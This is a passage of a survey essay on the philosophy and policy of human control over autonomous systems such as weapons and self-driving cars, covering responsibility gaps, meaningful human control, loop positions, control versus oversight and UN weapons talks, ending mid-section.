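# Human control of autonomous systems: causal influence, intervention and responsibility

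## What control and responsibility mean when a machine acts by itself

An autonomous system is a machine that, once switched on, selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Self-driving cars, some weapons and some software fit this description to varying degrees. People design, sell, license and switch on these systems, but when a system causes harm, it may do so through an act that nobody chose. Researchers who study human control of these systems ask who, if anyone, is responsible for such an act, and what power over the machine a person must have had to be responsible. Philosophers have argued about this since 2004. Diplomats at the United Nations have discussed a narrower version of the question, about weapons, for more than a decade.

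### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when blame for a harm seems fitting but no human deserves it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for "learning automata", machines whose behaviour changes as they interact with their surroundings, and Robert Sparrow raised the same concern about autonomous weapons in 2007. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) summarise the reasoning in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. With its unstated steps added, the argument is as follows.

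1. A person is morally responsible for what a machine does only if that person could know how it would behave and could control it.
2. Nobody can adequately predict or control a machine that goes on learning while in use. (This is the premise that people lack control.)
3. So no person is morally responsible for what such a machine does.
4. The machine is not morally responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
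5. So when such a machine does a harm that seems to call for blame, nobody deserves the blame.

Matthias saw a dilemma in which society must either give up learning systems or accept that no person is responsible for what they do. The steps follow from one another, and hardly anyone wants to blame the machine, so anyone who wants to escape the dilemma has to reject step 1, 2 or 4.

How plausible premises 1 and 2 are depends on what a person must be able to predict. The operator of a system is the person who supervises or uses it while it runs. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when, or where. But the operator may know that it will strike some vehicle inside a given area within the hour. If control means foreseeing the particular strike, premise 2 is probably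 true, but premise 1 looks too strict, because a drunk driver deserves blame for a death even though he could not have predicted who would die. If foreseeing the general kind of outcome is enough, premise 1 is easier to accept, but premise 2 is often false.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object instead that the gap is much older than learning machines. Bureaucracies and corporations had long produced it, and it was known there as "the problem of many hands". Their example is a car with an automated driving system. One company builds the car, a second supplies its digital systems, a third supplies the machine learning, other drivers' trips provide data, and separate agencies set the technical standards, regulate the traffic and license the driver. After an avoidable crash, each of them may have a good excuse, because none of them could have predicted or prevented it alone. So a perfectly predictable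 machine could still leave a gap. They also reject the view, which they attribute to Simpson and Müller (2016), that the gap is a false problem. They argue that people who can systematically avoid blame have less reason to take care, that victims are less likely to be compensated, and that people with no proper target for their anger may blame a scapegoat.

They also identify three gaps besides the one in blame. A doctor may be unable to explain a diagnosis that software helped her reach. A public agency may be unable to account to citizens for decisions it made with a contractor's system. Engineers may be unaware of their duties regarding what they build, or may not care about them. These are real problems, but the arguments about causal influence and control mostly concern blame.

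### Kinds of responsibility and the conditions of blame

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsible" in 1968. A version of his list is mostly enough for the debate about machines: role, causal, legal and moral responsibility.

Suppose a self-driving delivery van hits a cyclist. The operator on board, whose job is to brake when the system fails, has role responsibility for the van's safety from the start of her shift, even if the van never crashes. Causal responsibility is a person's actual contribution to an outcome, whether or not the person is to blame. The dispatcher has some of it, because the van would not have hit the cyclist if he had sent it down another street. The delivery company may have legal responsibility and owe compensation under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise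 or blame. The operator has it if she saw the cyclist, had time to brake and did nothing, but the dispatcher ordinarily does not.

Three conditions usually have to hold before someone deserves blame. First, the person must be a moral agent, able to understand moral reasons and act on them. The operator meets this condition, but the van does not. Second, something the person did or failed to do must be causally linked to the harm. Third, the person must have known what was likely to happen, or should have known. An operator who missed the cyclist because she never looked up still meets this third condition, since she should have been watching.

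Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list the traditional conditions slightly differently, as intention, foreseeability and control. Control matters most of the three. It is stronger than a causal link, since the dispatcher had a causal link but no control over how the van steered. Premise 1 of the gap argument is too demanding if a causal link plus knowledge is enough for blame. If blame also requires control, then control needs to be defined.

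### Meaningful human control

The most common term is "meaningful human control", which means the kind of human control over an autonomous system that supposedly suffices to keep people responsible for what it does. The term began to spread in 2013, when Article 36, a British disarmament group, pressed governments to require such control over weapons. The link to responsibility is still central for campaigners. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the coalition Stop Killer Robots told government experts that meaningful responsibility is possible only where there is meaningful human control. This is premise 1, which the coalition asserted without argument.

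In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a philosophical definition of meaningful human control with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. Under the tracing condition, its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own moral role. Nothing in this definition is specific to weapons, so Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control as a design goal for automated driving, medical software and the systems that public agencies use.

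The US military instead refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), a directive on autonomy in weapons, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise such levels of judgment over the use of force. Its replacement, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), contains the same phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the reference to judgment but thought the department had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association also noted that nobody had explained what levels are "appropriate".

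Judgment differs from control. A commander exercises judgment when she decides, on good information, to launch a weapon. Control concerns what she can do about the weapon and its effects, including after the launch. Taken alone, the American phrase would permit a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as the commander judged well when she released it. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg News report.

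States discuss human control of autonomous weapons at the UN under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. A group of governmental experts (GGE) worked on a draft about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional version from December of that year, combines the two ideas in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It mostly lists limits for people to set beforehand. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and should prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate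 it in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy or deactivate itself. Because of that "and/or", a weapon that no human can stop could satisfy the clause.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to support such limits by keeping the requirements for realistic testing and for predictable, reliable targeting functions. It doubted that human control would be meaningful without them.

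The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but they agreed more on the wording about human control than on any particular duty. In an automatic transcript of a later preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair presents a requirement of control and human judgment as part of the agreed result. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs were gone. Russia agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its form. Turkey said for the record, in another automatic United Nations transcript, that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

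The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. States agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, and that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. The existing law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, but at the end of 2026 the convention has no protocol dedicated to them.

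### In, on and off the loop

Engineers and soldiers often describe human control by where the person stands relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person initiates or approves the action, as when an officer authorises each launch of an interceptor. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is off the loop when nobody can intervene while the system runs, for example because it has lost its radio link or acts too fast for a person to respond.

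American targeting doctrine is moving along this scale, at least on paper. A revision the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop" and looks ahead to systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

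How much a person controls an autonomous system depends on more than their position in the loop. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes humans in the loop who only approve decisions a computer has already made, in systems whose builders never meant their judgment to have any effect. A human on the loop has more control only if they understand the system and can act before the harm occurs. Nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection in real time, and reviewing AI-written code changes in real time achieves little when even the developers do not understand the effects. Autopilots, medical infusion pumps and industrial robots all run within fixed limits under continuous human monitoring, yet they still sometimes fail through error, miscommunication or alert fatigue. A change of use can also remove control, even if the machine stays the same. For example, a self-driving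 car that relies on a driver to take over in heavy rain may no longer be safe if someone uses it to transport children, who cannot take over.

The ability to intervene is the power to stop, correct or redirect a system, whether or not anyone uses that power. The person must actually have this power, and a red button alone does not show that they do.

### Control and oversight

Much regulation outside the military, such as the European Union's AI Act, calls for "human oversight". Manheim and Homewood object that regulators and researchers use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, and they propose to separate them. They define control as operational measures taken before or while the system acts to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, remedy them or give people incentives to avoid future ones. Some oversight also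 prevents failures, but only through a control. For example, an alarm that alerts a supervisor to an anomaly can't prevent a failure unless she has some way to act on it.

Whether a person's action counts as control or oversight depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. In Manheim and Homewood's factory example, an automated line makes products and a human inspector rejects the bad ones. If the system is only the production line, the inspector performs oversight, because the defect already exists when she finds it. If the system includes her, she is a human in the loop and her rejections are part of its control, because they keep defective products from leaving the building. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management and ask them to document it.

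The choice is less free when assigning blame. An inspector who only sees a product after it has hurt someone could not have prevented that injury, whatever her job title, though she may deserve blame for the next one. Oversight also works best where someone can reverse the damage, which is possible for a fraudulent bank payment but not for a missile strike. Manheim and Homewood do not claim that meeting their requirements would make anyone accountable.

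### Two questions

A person has causal influence over an outcome when it depends on what they do, directly or through a system that acts for them. If responsibility follows causal influence, premise 2 of the gap argument is much weaker, because people influence machines whose particular acts they cannot predict. But the dispatcher also influenced the crash, and a theory that blames him is mistaken. Some writers argue that the machine's own control matters too, and describe a control gap between the causal control an artificial agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate.

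The other question is whether being able to intervene in a system differs from having it act in line with one's goals. Manheim and Homewood quote a definition from the management literature that makes control a capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a system under meaningful human control as one aligned with the relevant human reasons and capacities. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. One van might have a working brake within the operator's reach but drive in a way she dislikes, while another might drive as she wants but have no brake. If each van hits a cyclist, is she responsible for both crashes, and for the same reason?

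## Arguments that responsibility rests on causal influence

The operator of a van without a brake cannot stop it, but she could have refused to switch it on. If responsibility rests on causal influence, switching it on may be enough to make her responsible for a crash. Several philosophers defend views of this kind, but they disagree about how closely an outcome must depend on a person's choice and whether the person must also have been able to prevent it.

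### Robust tracking control

The most exact version comes from Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control, and then denies that the commander of an autonomous weapon lacks it. He calls his notion robust tracking control. An agent has control over whether an outcome occurs if:

1. there is an order the agent can give;
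2. if the agent gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
3. if the agent did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

The outcome then "tracks" the order, as a lamp tracks its switch. "Order" covers any instruction a machine can process, so the definition also applies to civilians. Making an outcome more likely is not enough for control. Someone who leaves a gate open makes a burglary more likely, but the burglary might have happened with the gate shut.

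The words "in all relevantly similar situations" exclude flukes. Without them, a commander whose defective missile hit its target by luck would pass the test, because on the standard reading of such conditionals, "if she gave the order, the outcome would occur" is automatically true whenever she gave the order and the outcome occurred. Himmelreich requires the outcome to follow the order across the whole range of similar situations, but he leaves open which situations those are. If dust storms blind a weapon's sensors, its commander controls much less when the range includes dust storms than when it includes only clear days. Two people who agree on every fact about a strike could therefore disagree about whether she controlled it, because they count different situations as similar.

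He claims only that these conditions are sufficient for control, so someone who fails to meet them may still have control of another kind. To defeat the responsibility-gap argument, he needs to show that commanders control something relevant, but he does not need to define control in general.

None of the conditions concerns the content of the order. Himmelreich uses this to allow for mistakes, since a commander can control an outcome she never intended. More strangely, it also means that she can have robust tracking control over a weapon that does the opposite of what she tells it. Suppose a weapon with crossed wires shoots whenever it receives the message "hold fire" and otherwise sits idle. A commander who can send that message has robust tracking control over the shooting, because such control is a power to make a difference. This seems right if she knows about the wiring, since she can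 use the message as a trigger. If she doesn't know, she still has control, but her ignorance may excuse her.

### What a commander controls

In Himmelreich's simplest case, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a specific enemy compound at a set time, and it does. A reliable weapon would do the same in all similar situations, and nobody else would have ordered the strike. The commander controls the bombing, even though a machine carries it out.

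In his second, harder case, the commander orders the weapon to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, then loses all contact with it. The weapon finds a target that it must engage immediately or not at all, and bombs it. Given the same order in similar situations, it would have bombed something else or nothing, so the bombing of this target does not track the order. Himmelreich concludes that the commander does not control the bombing. His condition is only sufficient for control, so failing to meet it does not strictly show that control is absent. But his opponents already believe that the commander lacks control here, so conceding this does not weaken his argument.

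He then distinguishes two outcomes:

- **Outcome A:** the commander deploys the weapon and it bombs this particular target.
- **Outcome B:** the commander deploys the weapon and it bombs some target or none.

If A happens, B must happen too, but B can happen without A. He calls A a particular outcome and B a probabilistic one. The commander lacks control over A but has control over B, because the weapon might bomb something if she gives the order and will bomb nothing if she does not.

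The argument depends heavily on the mention of deployment in B. Without it, B would be "the weapon bombs some target or none", which is true whatever anybody does, so nobody could control it. Because B includes deployment, it happens exactly when she deploys the weapon, so she controls a risk of harm, as Himmelreich himself says. She may not even control whether the weapon bombs anything, since in some similar situations it would find no target.

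This leaves three claims that cannot all be true: the commander does not control A, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for A. Himmelreich rejects the third and holds that she is responsible for taking the risk. He argues that people are right to demand an explanation from her after the bombing, but that their intuitions are much less clear about exactly which outcome she is responsible for. He compares her to a killer who operates a machine that randomly kills exactly one of two victims. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but nobody doubts that he is responsible.

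The comparison is weakened by a difference between the two cases. The killer's machine always kills somebody, so he controls whether somebody dies, whereas the weapon on patrol may kill nobody. A closer comparison is a man who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger. He controls only the risk of a death. If the stranger dies, many people would blame him for the death as well as for the risk. On Himmelreich's account, blaming him for the death has to be a loose way of speaking.

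Himmelreich also considers outcomes contrary to an order. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, who will otherwise die. Everyone knows the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger die. The commander may deserve no blame, but he must answer for his decision even though he hoped for the opposite result. Himmelreich applies this to a drone that is ordered to engage legitimate targets but bombs soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. Its commander controlled the risk of such a mistake, and the mistake doesn't release her from responsibility.

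A critic could object that the commander could not have predicted the mistake. Himmelreich thinks the possibility was easy to foresee, because neither humans nor machines are perfect at telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. Armies test weapons and tell commanders how often the weapons malfunction, and we rightly expect more foresight from people when the stakes are high. This is a good answer for familiar kinds of error, but a weaker one for kinds that no test has produced. Himmelreich also leaves open how improbable an outcome can be and still belong to the risk the commander took.

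Even if this argument succeeds, it mostly establishes that the commander is answerable, meaning that she has a duty to explain herself and perhaps to apologise. Whether she also deserves blame depends on whether she was reckless or negligent. A careful commander may have a lot to explain without deserving blame, so the argument will not satisfy someone who believes that a person deserves blame for the dead soldiers. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, adds that the appeal to commanders does not help where nobody has such a role, and gives the example of self-driving cars that make errors their developers could not reasonably predict. The owner of such a car gives it an order, in the broad sense, and controls whether it goes out on the road, but the risk is small and she is ordinarily entitled to take it.

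### Control without an alternative

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defended a less demanding view in 1998. Van de Poel and Sand (2023) explain in *Responsibility beyond control* that this view distinguishes two kinds of control. Regulative control, unlike guidance control, involves the possibility of acting otherwise or bringing about a different result. A person has guidance control over an action if it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and responds to reasons, such as ordinary deliberation. Fischer and Ravizza illustrate the difference with a learner who steers a dual-control car to the right. Her instructor would have forced the car to the right if she had tried to go anywhere else, but he never touches the controls. She therefore has guidance control of the car, even though she could not have made it go another way.

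Himmelreich models robust tracking control on regulative control, so he asks more of the commander than Fischer and Ravizza think necessary. They think guidance control is enough because of a type of example that Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969. Black wants Jones to commit a certain act, and can and would force him to do it if he showed any sign of deciding against it. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet he seems fully responsible for it, because Black had no part in what happened. Critics object that Jones did have one alternative, since he could have shown the sign that would have prompted Black to act. Defenders answer that this flicker of freedom is too slight to explain his responsibility.

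Does the lesson carry over to an operator whose veto would have failed? Suppose she is watching an autonomous weapon that somebody else launched. She sees it turn towards a bus full of civilians, has time to press the stop button, and decides not to. Unknown to her, the button's cable is broken, so the weapon would have struck the bus even if she had pressed the button.

Like Jones, the operator had no alternative, but Jones carried out the act, and the harm came from his decision. Her decision contributed nothing to the strike, because the weapon followed its programming and would have done the same if she had been asleep. If she had launched the weapon herself in order to destroy the bus, the harm would have come from her decision, and the broken cable would no more affect her responsibility than Black affects Jones's.

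Fischer and Ravizza's condition for consequences supports this result. It applies to a consequence described in general terms, such as "the bus is destroyed", whoever or whatever destroys it. A person has guidance control over such a consequence only if a different bodily movement would have led to a different outcome. To test this, we hold the actual process fixed and ignore "triggering events", meaning other causes that could have produced the same consequence but never occurred. The broken cable is part of the actual process, so it stays broken in the test, and pressing the button would change nothing. The operator therefore lacks guidance control over the destruction of the bus.

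In another version, the cable works, but a second weapon would have fired at the bus if she had stopped the first. Because the second weapon never fires, we ignore it, and without it her veto would have saved the bus. She therefore has guidance control in this version, even though she could not have saved the civilians in either one. Her inaction let the actual attack go ahead only in the version where the cable works.

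Fischer and Ravizza reach a similar verdict about a man who decides not to swim out to a drowning child, unaware that sharks would have stopped him. He is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he may be responsible for failing to try. Likewise, the operator with the broken button deserves blame for not pressing it when she believed it worked. Frankfurt-style cases therefore support the claim that responsibility does not require the ability to intervene, but only for people who launch a system. People who only supervise one, with a veto that could not have interrupted the attack, are responsible for their own decision but not for the deaths.

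Fischer and Ravizza set a looser condition for consequences described together with how they came about. The person needs guidance control over some act, and it must be reasonable to expect them to believe that the consequence will or may result from it. The commander of the patrolling weapon plausibly meets this condition for outcome A, because she gave the order freely and should have believed that it might lead to the bombing of such a target. This gives her control over the particular bombing, which avoids Himmelreich's conflict. But "may result" also covers the dispatcher who sends a delivery van down a busy street. He should believe that a crash may result, yet he ordinarily deserves no blame for one. On this view he can have control over the crash, so he must be blameless for some other reason, such as that the risk was a reasonable one to take.

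### Several people and one outcome

Overdetermination, where an outcome has more causes than it needs, is a problem for tests of this kind. If two commanders independently order the same strike, it would go ahead even if one of them had not ordered it, so neither has robust tracking control over it. Himmelreich sets such cases aside by assuming an idealised army in which no two commanders at the same level have overlapping domains. The case doesn't refute his condition, which is only sufficient for responsibility, but it leaves open whether the two commanders are responsible. Anyone who treated the condition as necessary would have to conclude that neither is.

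Under Fischer and Ravizza's condition, people in such cases are not responsible. Van de Poel and Sand discuss an example that Gunnar Björnsson introduced in 2011. Three people, unaware of one another, each pour some of a substance into a lake. Two portions are enough to poison it. The lake would therefore have been poisoned even if one of them had not poured, so none of the three had control. Van de Poel and Sand think that all three are equally responsible. They suggest a weaker requirement, that the person's action make a difference in at least one possible scenario. For instance, if only two people had poured, each portion would have been decisive.

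They concede that this requirement may be too weak, and it probably is. Someone who adds a single drop meets it, because the others could have stopped one drop short of the poisonous dose. They believe an acceptable requirement lies between the two.

Autonomous systems usually have many contributors. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap reduces to the problem of many hands and collective agency. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many responsible agents where others see none. On Miller's (2025) account of weapons, politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, to be unpredictable are morally responsible if the decision leads to unjust harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information are jointly responsible with them.

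Many people can contribute to a harm without any of them being to blame, if each has a good excuse. This may be true of the companies and agencies behind Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's self-driving car. But "I could not have prevented it alone" is a poor excuse for somebody who knew of the danger and could have warned the others or refused to take part. Miller's argument is convincing for contributors of that kind, but it does not apply to those who had no reason to suspect anything.

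### Control exercised in advance

Most of a commander's influence over an autonomous weapon comes before the launch. Wood (2026) argues that this influence can amount to meaningful human control even over an off-the-loop weapon, which nobody can call back. He borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood holds that humans need to be only in the policy loop.

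His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to find its targets. It can distinguish tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can restrict what the weapon might do by keeping it out of farmland, or by sending it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be in the fields. She can restrict it further by limiting its range, loading it with a small charge and setting it to deactivate after an hour. She can also choose which sensors must agree before it attacks, set the level of confidence required, and give it a list of markings that identify things it must never strike.

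Such constraints also increase control under Himmelreich's definition. In a large region with many possible targets, the commander controls little more than a risk. In a small area that contains one tank and nothing the weapon could mistake for it, her order leads to that tank's destruction in nearly all similar situations. The more similar situations in which her constraints secure the same result, the closer she comes to controlling the particular outcome.

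Wood adds that requiring direct control over each attack would rule out anti-missile systems that armies have used for decades, since these often have to react without waiting for a person. To answer the objection from unpredictability, he gives the example of a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that there might also be civilians inside. The soldier can't predict where the fragments will go, but he controls the grenade. Wood argues that someone using a risky tool doesn't fully control the outcome, and that the same is true of almost everything people do.

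This answer separates control over a weapon from control over its effects, and makes the first very easy to have. Wood says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful human control over his gun but exercises it with gross negligence. That is plausible as a claim about blame, since the man is responsible for whatever his bullets hit. But it means that a weapon can be under meaningful human control while someone uses it very dangerously, so governments that want to protect civilians would need further rules about how people use that control.

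His defence is also limited because it assumes that the people deploying weapons act in good faith and are competent to use them, and it excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Matthias was concerned with machines that do keep learning, so the defence hardly answers him. Miller, who discusses such weapons, thinks unpredictability reduces control by degrees. The loss may be small if, for example, the weapon cannot learn during a mission, carries a small charge, has a short range and operates where civilians have long since left. Even so, Miller would prohibit weapons with no human in or on the loop, because he thinks only people can understand and apply moral principles such as proportionality, which need judgment in changing circumstances. The two men disagree about whether off-the-loop weapons are acceptable, but both hold that the people who deploy them can be responsible.

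Wood also contrasts "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has decided, with "will-offloading" systems, to which people hand over the decision. His main example of offloading is software that recommends targets. A human approves each strike, but one who defers to the recommendation has no control over the strike. He accepts that good design and training can prevent this. On his account, a commander may have more control over a weapon she cannot recall than an analyst has over a strike he approves.

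The Australian researcher Kate Devitt has proposed recording such decisions in "advance control directives", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they later became unable to decide. Before deployment, a commander would authorise particular actions in particular circumstances. This could be useful where events move too fast for a person to follow, or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive. A written directive also makes it harder for a commander to claim later that she never considered some possibility.

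The medical comparison is imperfect, though, because doctors can usually ask what a patient would have wanted in a situation the document does not cover, whereas a weapon can only apply its parameters. A directive therefore gives a commander good control over the situations she anticipated, but in others she controls only the risk she took by signing it.

### Control gaps instead of responsibility gaps

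If people can be responsible through earlier choices, there may be no responsibility gaps left to explain. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that such gaps cannot exist. On their definition of a gap, blame for what an artificial agent did really is fitting, although no human being can be blamed for it. Artificial agents here include organisations as well as machines. Their argument is short:

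1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it to someone.
4. So it can't be true both that blame is fitting and that nobody can be blamed.

The argument needs an extra assumption when the artificial agent is a moral agent, because the agent could then deserve all the blame and no human would have to deserve any. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think this is usually true of organisations and not of machines. For machines, the argument is valid on their definition, but a defender of gaps can change the definition. There is no contradiction if blame only seems fitting to victims and onlookers and nobody deserves it. Himmelreich's definition also avoids the contradiction. He says a gap exists when an agent without moral agency does something for which nobody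 is responsible, but for which a human who did the same thing would be responsible.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call that comparison an anthropomorphic mistake. A machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child than an adult, and when a young child breaks something, we do not think any blame is missing. The objection has some force, but people send machines to do dangerous jobs they would never give a child. When an army replaces a pilot with a drone, it is natural to ask what happened to the pilot's responsibility.

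They also explain why people are too quick to see responsibility gaps. Sometimes a harm is a blameless accident, so there is no blame to assign. In other cases someone is indirectly to blame, for an earlier choice that led to the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment of the crash, but he is to blame for getting into the car. The person indirectly to blame may also be someone other than the one who caused the harm. If you sabotage another driver's car, you may well be to blame for the accident that follows.

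To apply this to machines, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators from "enablers", a group that includes designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators. In one example, a factory's safety officers and managers neglect to put crucial safety measures in place, and a machine injures a worker. The operators have an excuse because the safety measures were not their job, and the enablers are indirectly to blame. A fully self-driving car has no operators, but its engineers may be to blame in the same way. By the same reasoning, someone who builds a machine to do wrong in order to avoid blame is to blame for doing so.

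On this view, the real problem is a control gap, which an agent has exactly when its actual causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine that lacks this ability can emulate it by behaving as if it responded to such reasons. How much control the machine needs depends on risk, and it has a control gap when it exposes others to a risk that is morally unacceptable for that type of agent. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home safely, while a sober and careful driver who is briefly blinded by the sun may cause a terrible accident without having one.

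Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that enablers have a "duty of moral control" to prevent or close control gaps. It is a second-order duty, because it requires enablers to put the machine in a position to meet its other requirements. They can give the machine moral agency, if that ever becomes possible, or give operators meaningful human control over it. They can also reduce the control it needs by adding safety barriers or restricting where it may operate, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas. Enablers who fail in this duty are directly to blame for the control gap and indirectly for any accident it causes. Some critics thought the account would permit any machine that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that machines may well have to meet higher standards than humans.

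Control gaps improve on the older idea in at least one respect, because engineers and regulators can look for them before anyone is hurt. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude too quickly that if an artificial agent has a control gap, its enablers must have failed in their duty. Suppose that a self-driving car has a dangerous fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. The risk is unacceptable, so there is a control gap, but the engineers did everything anyone could ask of them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could call the resulting death a blameless accident. They may well be right, but these are the cases that worried Matthias and Sparrow, and the victim's family would still have nobody to blame.

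Veluwenkamp (2025), one of the two authors, has since argued in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* that the current concept is defective and should be split in two rather than abandoned. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment concerns whether control is in the right place. The split is useful because the two problems need different remedies. If a car's maker has deleted the records that would show which supplier was negligent, better record-keeping would help investigators identify who is to blame. If the person who is supposed to supervise the car has no working brake, even a perfect record of the crash would not give her one.

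### Matching responsibility to ability and authority

Responsibility can also end up with the wrong person. In 2022, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed that the responsibility attributed to a human should be commensurate with that human's ability and authority to control the system. Ability is what the person can actually do, and authority is what they are permitted to do. A person can have one without the other. A safety driver whose brake is broken is permitted to brake but can't, while a passenger may be able to grab the wheel even though the company has forbidden them to touch it.

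Basing responsibility on causal influence is hard to fault as a rule for designing jobs. A company that makes an operator responsible for a van's safety should give her both a working brake and permission to use it. If it gives her neither, it should not hold her responsible for failing to stop the van.

The rule needs qualification when it is used to assign blame. A drunk driver has little ability to control his car, but that is his own fault. A commander has no power over an off-the-loop weapon after launch, but she had complete power over whether to launch it. The relevant ability therefore has to include what a person could have done earlier. If two commanders each have full authority and ability to cancel a strike, neither becomes half as responsible because the other exists, so "commensurate" should not be read as dividing a fixed amount of blame. Formal models are attempts to describe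 how responsibility comes in degrees. Ability and authority also leave out knowledge, and a person with full power over a machine may still have an excuse if they lacked it.

### Responsibility for things not yet under control

In all these proposals, control comes before responsibility. Van de Poel and Sand argue that responsibility sometimes comes first. Their example is a woman who worries about dangerous traffic in her neighbourhood. She has no power over speed limits or traffic lights, so others could not reasonably hold her responsible for making the streets safe. But she can take on that responsibility herself and then seek the power she needs, for instance by organising her neighbours or getting elected to the city council.

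Van de Poel and Sand are mainly discussing forward-looking responsibility, an obligation to see to it that something happens, so their position is not a counterexample to the view that responsibility rests on causal influence. They still hold that a person is blameworthy only for what was under their control, and they require at least guidance control. On their view, even forward-looking responsibility depends on influence, because the person must reasonably believe that some process would bring about the result and that she has or can acquire control over the actions needed to supervise it.

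They also allow for two milder kinds of backward-looking responsibility. If someone slaps you during a conversation, you may fairly demand an explanation, even if he had a seizure. If you are hurt, he may also owe you help once he has recovered. So a person may have to explain a harm, or help repair it, without having controlled it. A company whose vans injure people through an undetectable fault could owe an explanation and compensation without deserving blame.

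Taking on responsibility is usually admirable rather than required, and it can be unwise, since the new obligations may conflict with old ones and the attempt to gain control may create new risks. But it may become a duty, and van de Poel and Sand mention three considerations that count towards one: how serious and urgent the problem is, whether the person has unique capabilities for dealing with it, and how closely the person is connected to it. All three apply strongly to the maker of a self-driving van that has begun to hit cyclists. The maker may have had no control over the first crash, but it can investigate the fault, recall the vans or add a brake. If it does none of these, it is to blame for the next crash on any of the accounts of influence above.

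## Whether the ability to intervene differs from alignment with a person's goals

In accounts based on causal influence, human control depends on what a person could have changed. In other accounts, it depends on whether a machine responds to people's reasons for wanting it to behave one way or another, so a system may be under human control even if nobody can stop it, and a working stop button does not guarantee control.

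### The tracking and tracing conditions

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. In Fischer and Ravizza's account, the mechanism that has to respond to reasons, such as deliberation, is mostly inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the machine in the mechanism, so when a commander acts through an autonomous weapon, the commander and the weapon together have to respond to reasons.

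A weapon fails the tracking condition if it detects children perfectly but attacks anyway, because it does not respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. It also fails if it is programmed to spare children but its cameras cannot recognise them, because it does not respond to the facts.

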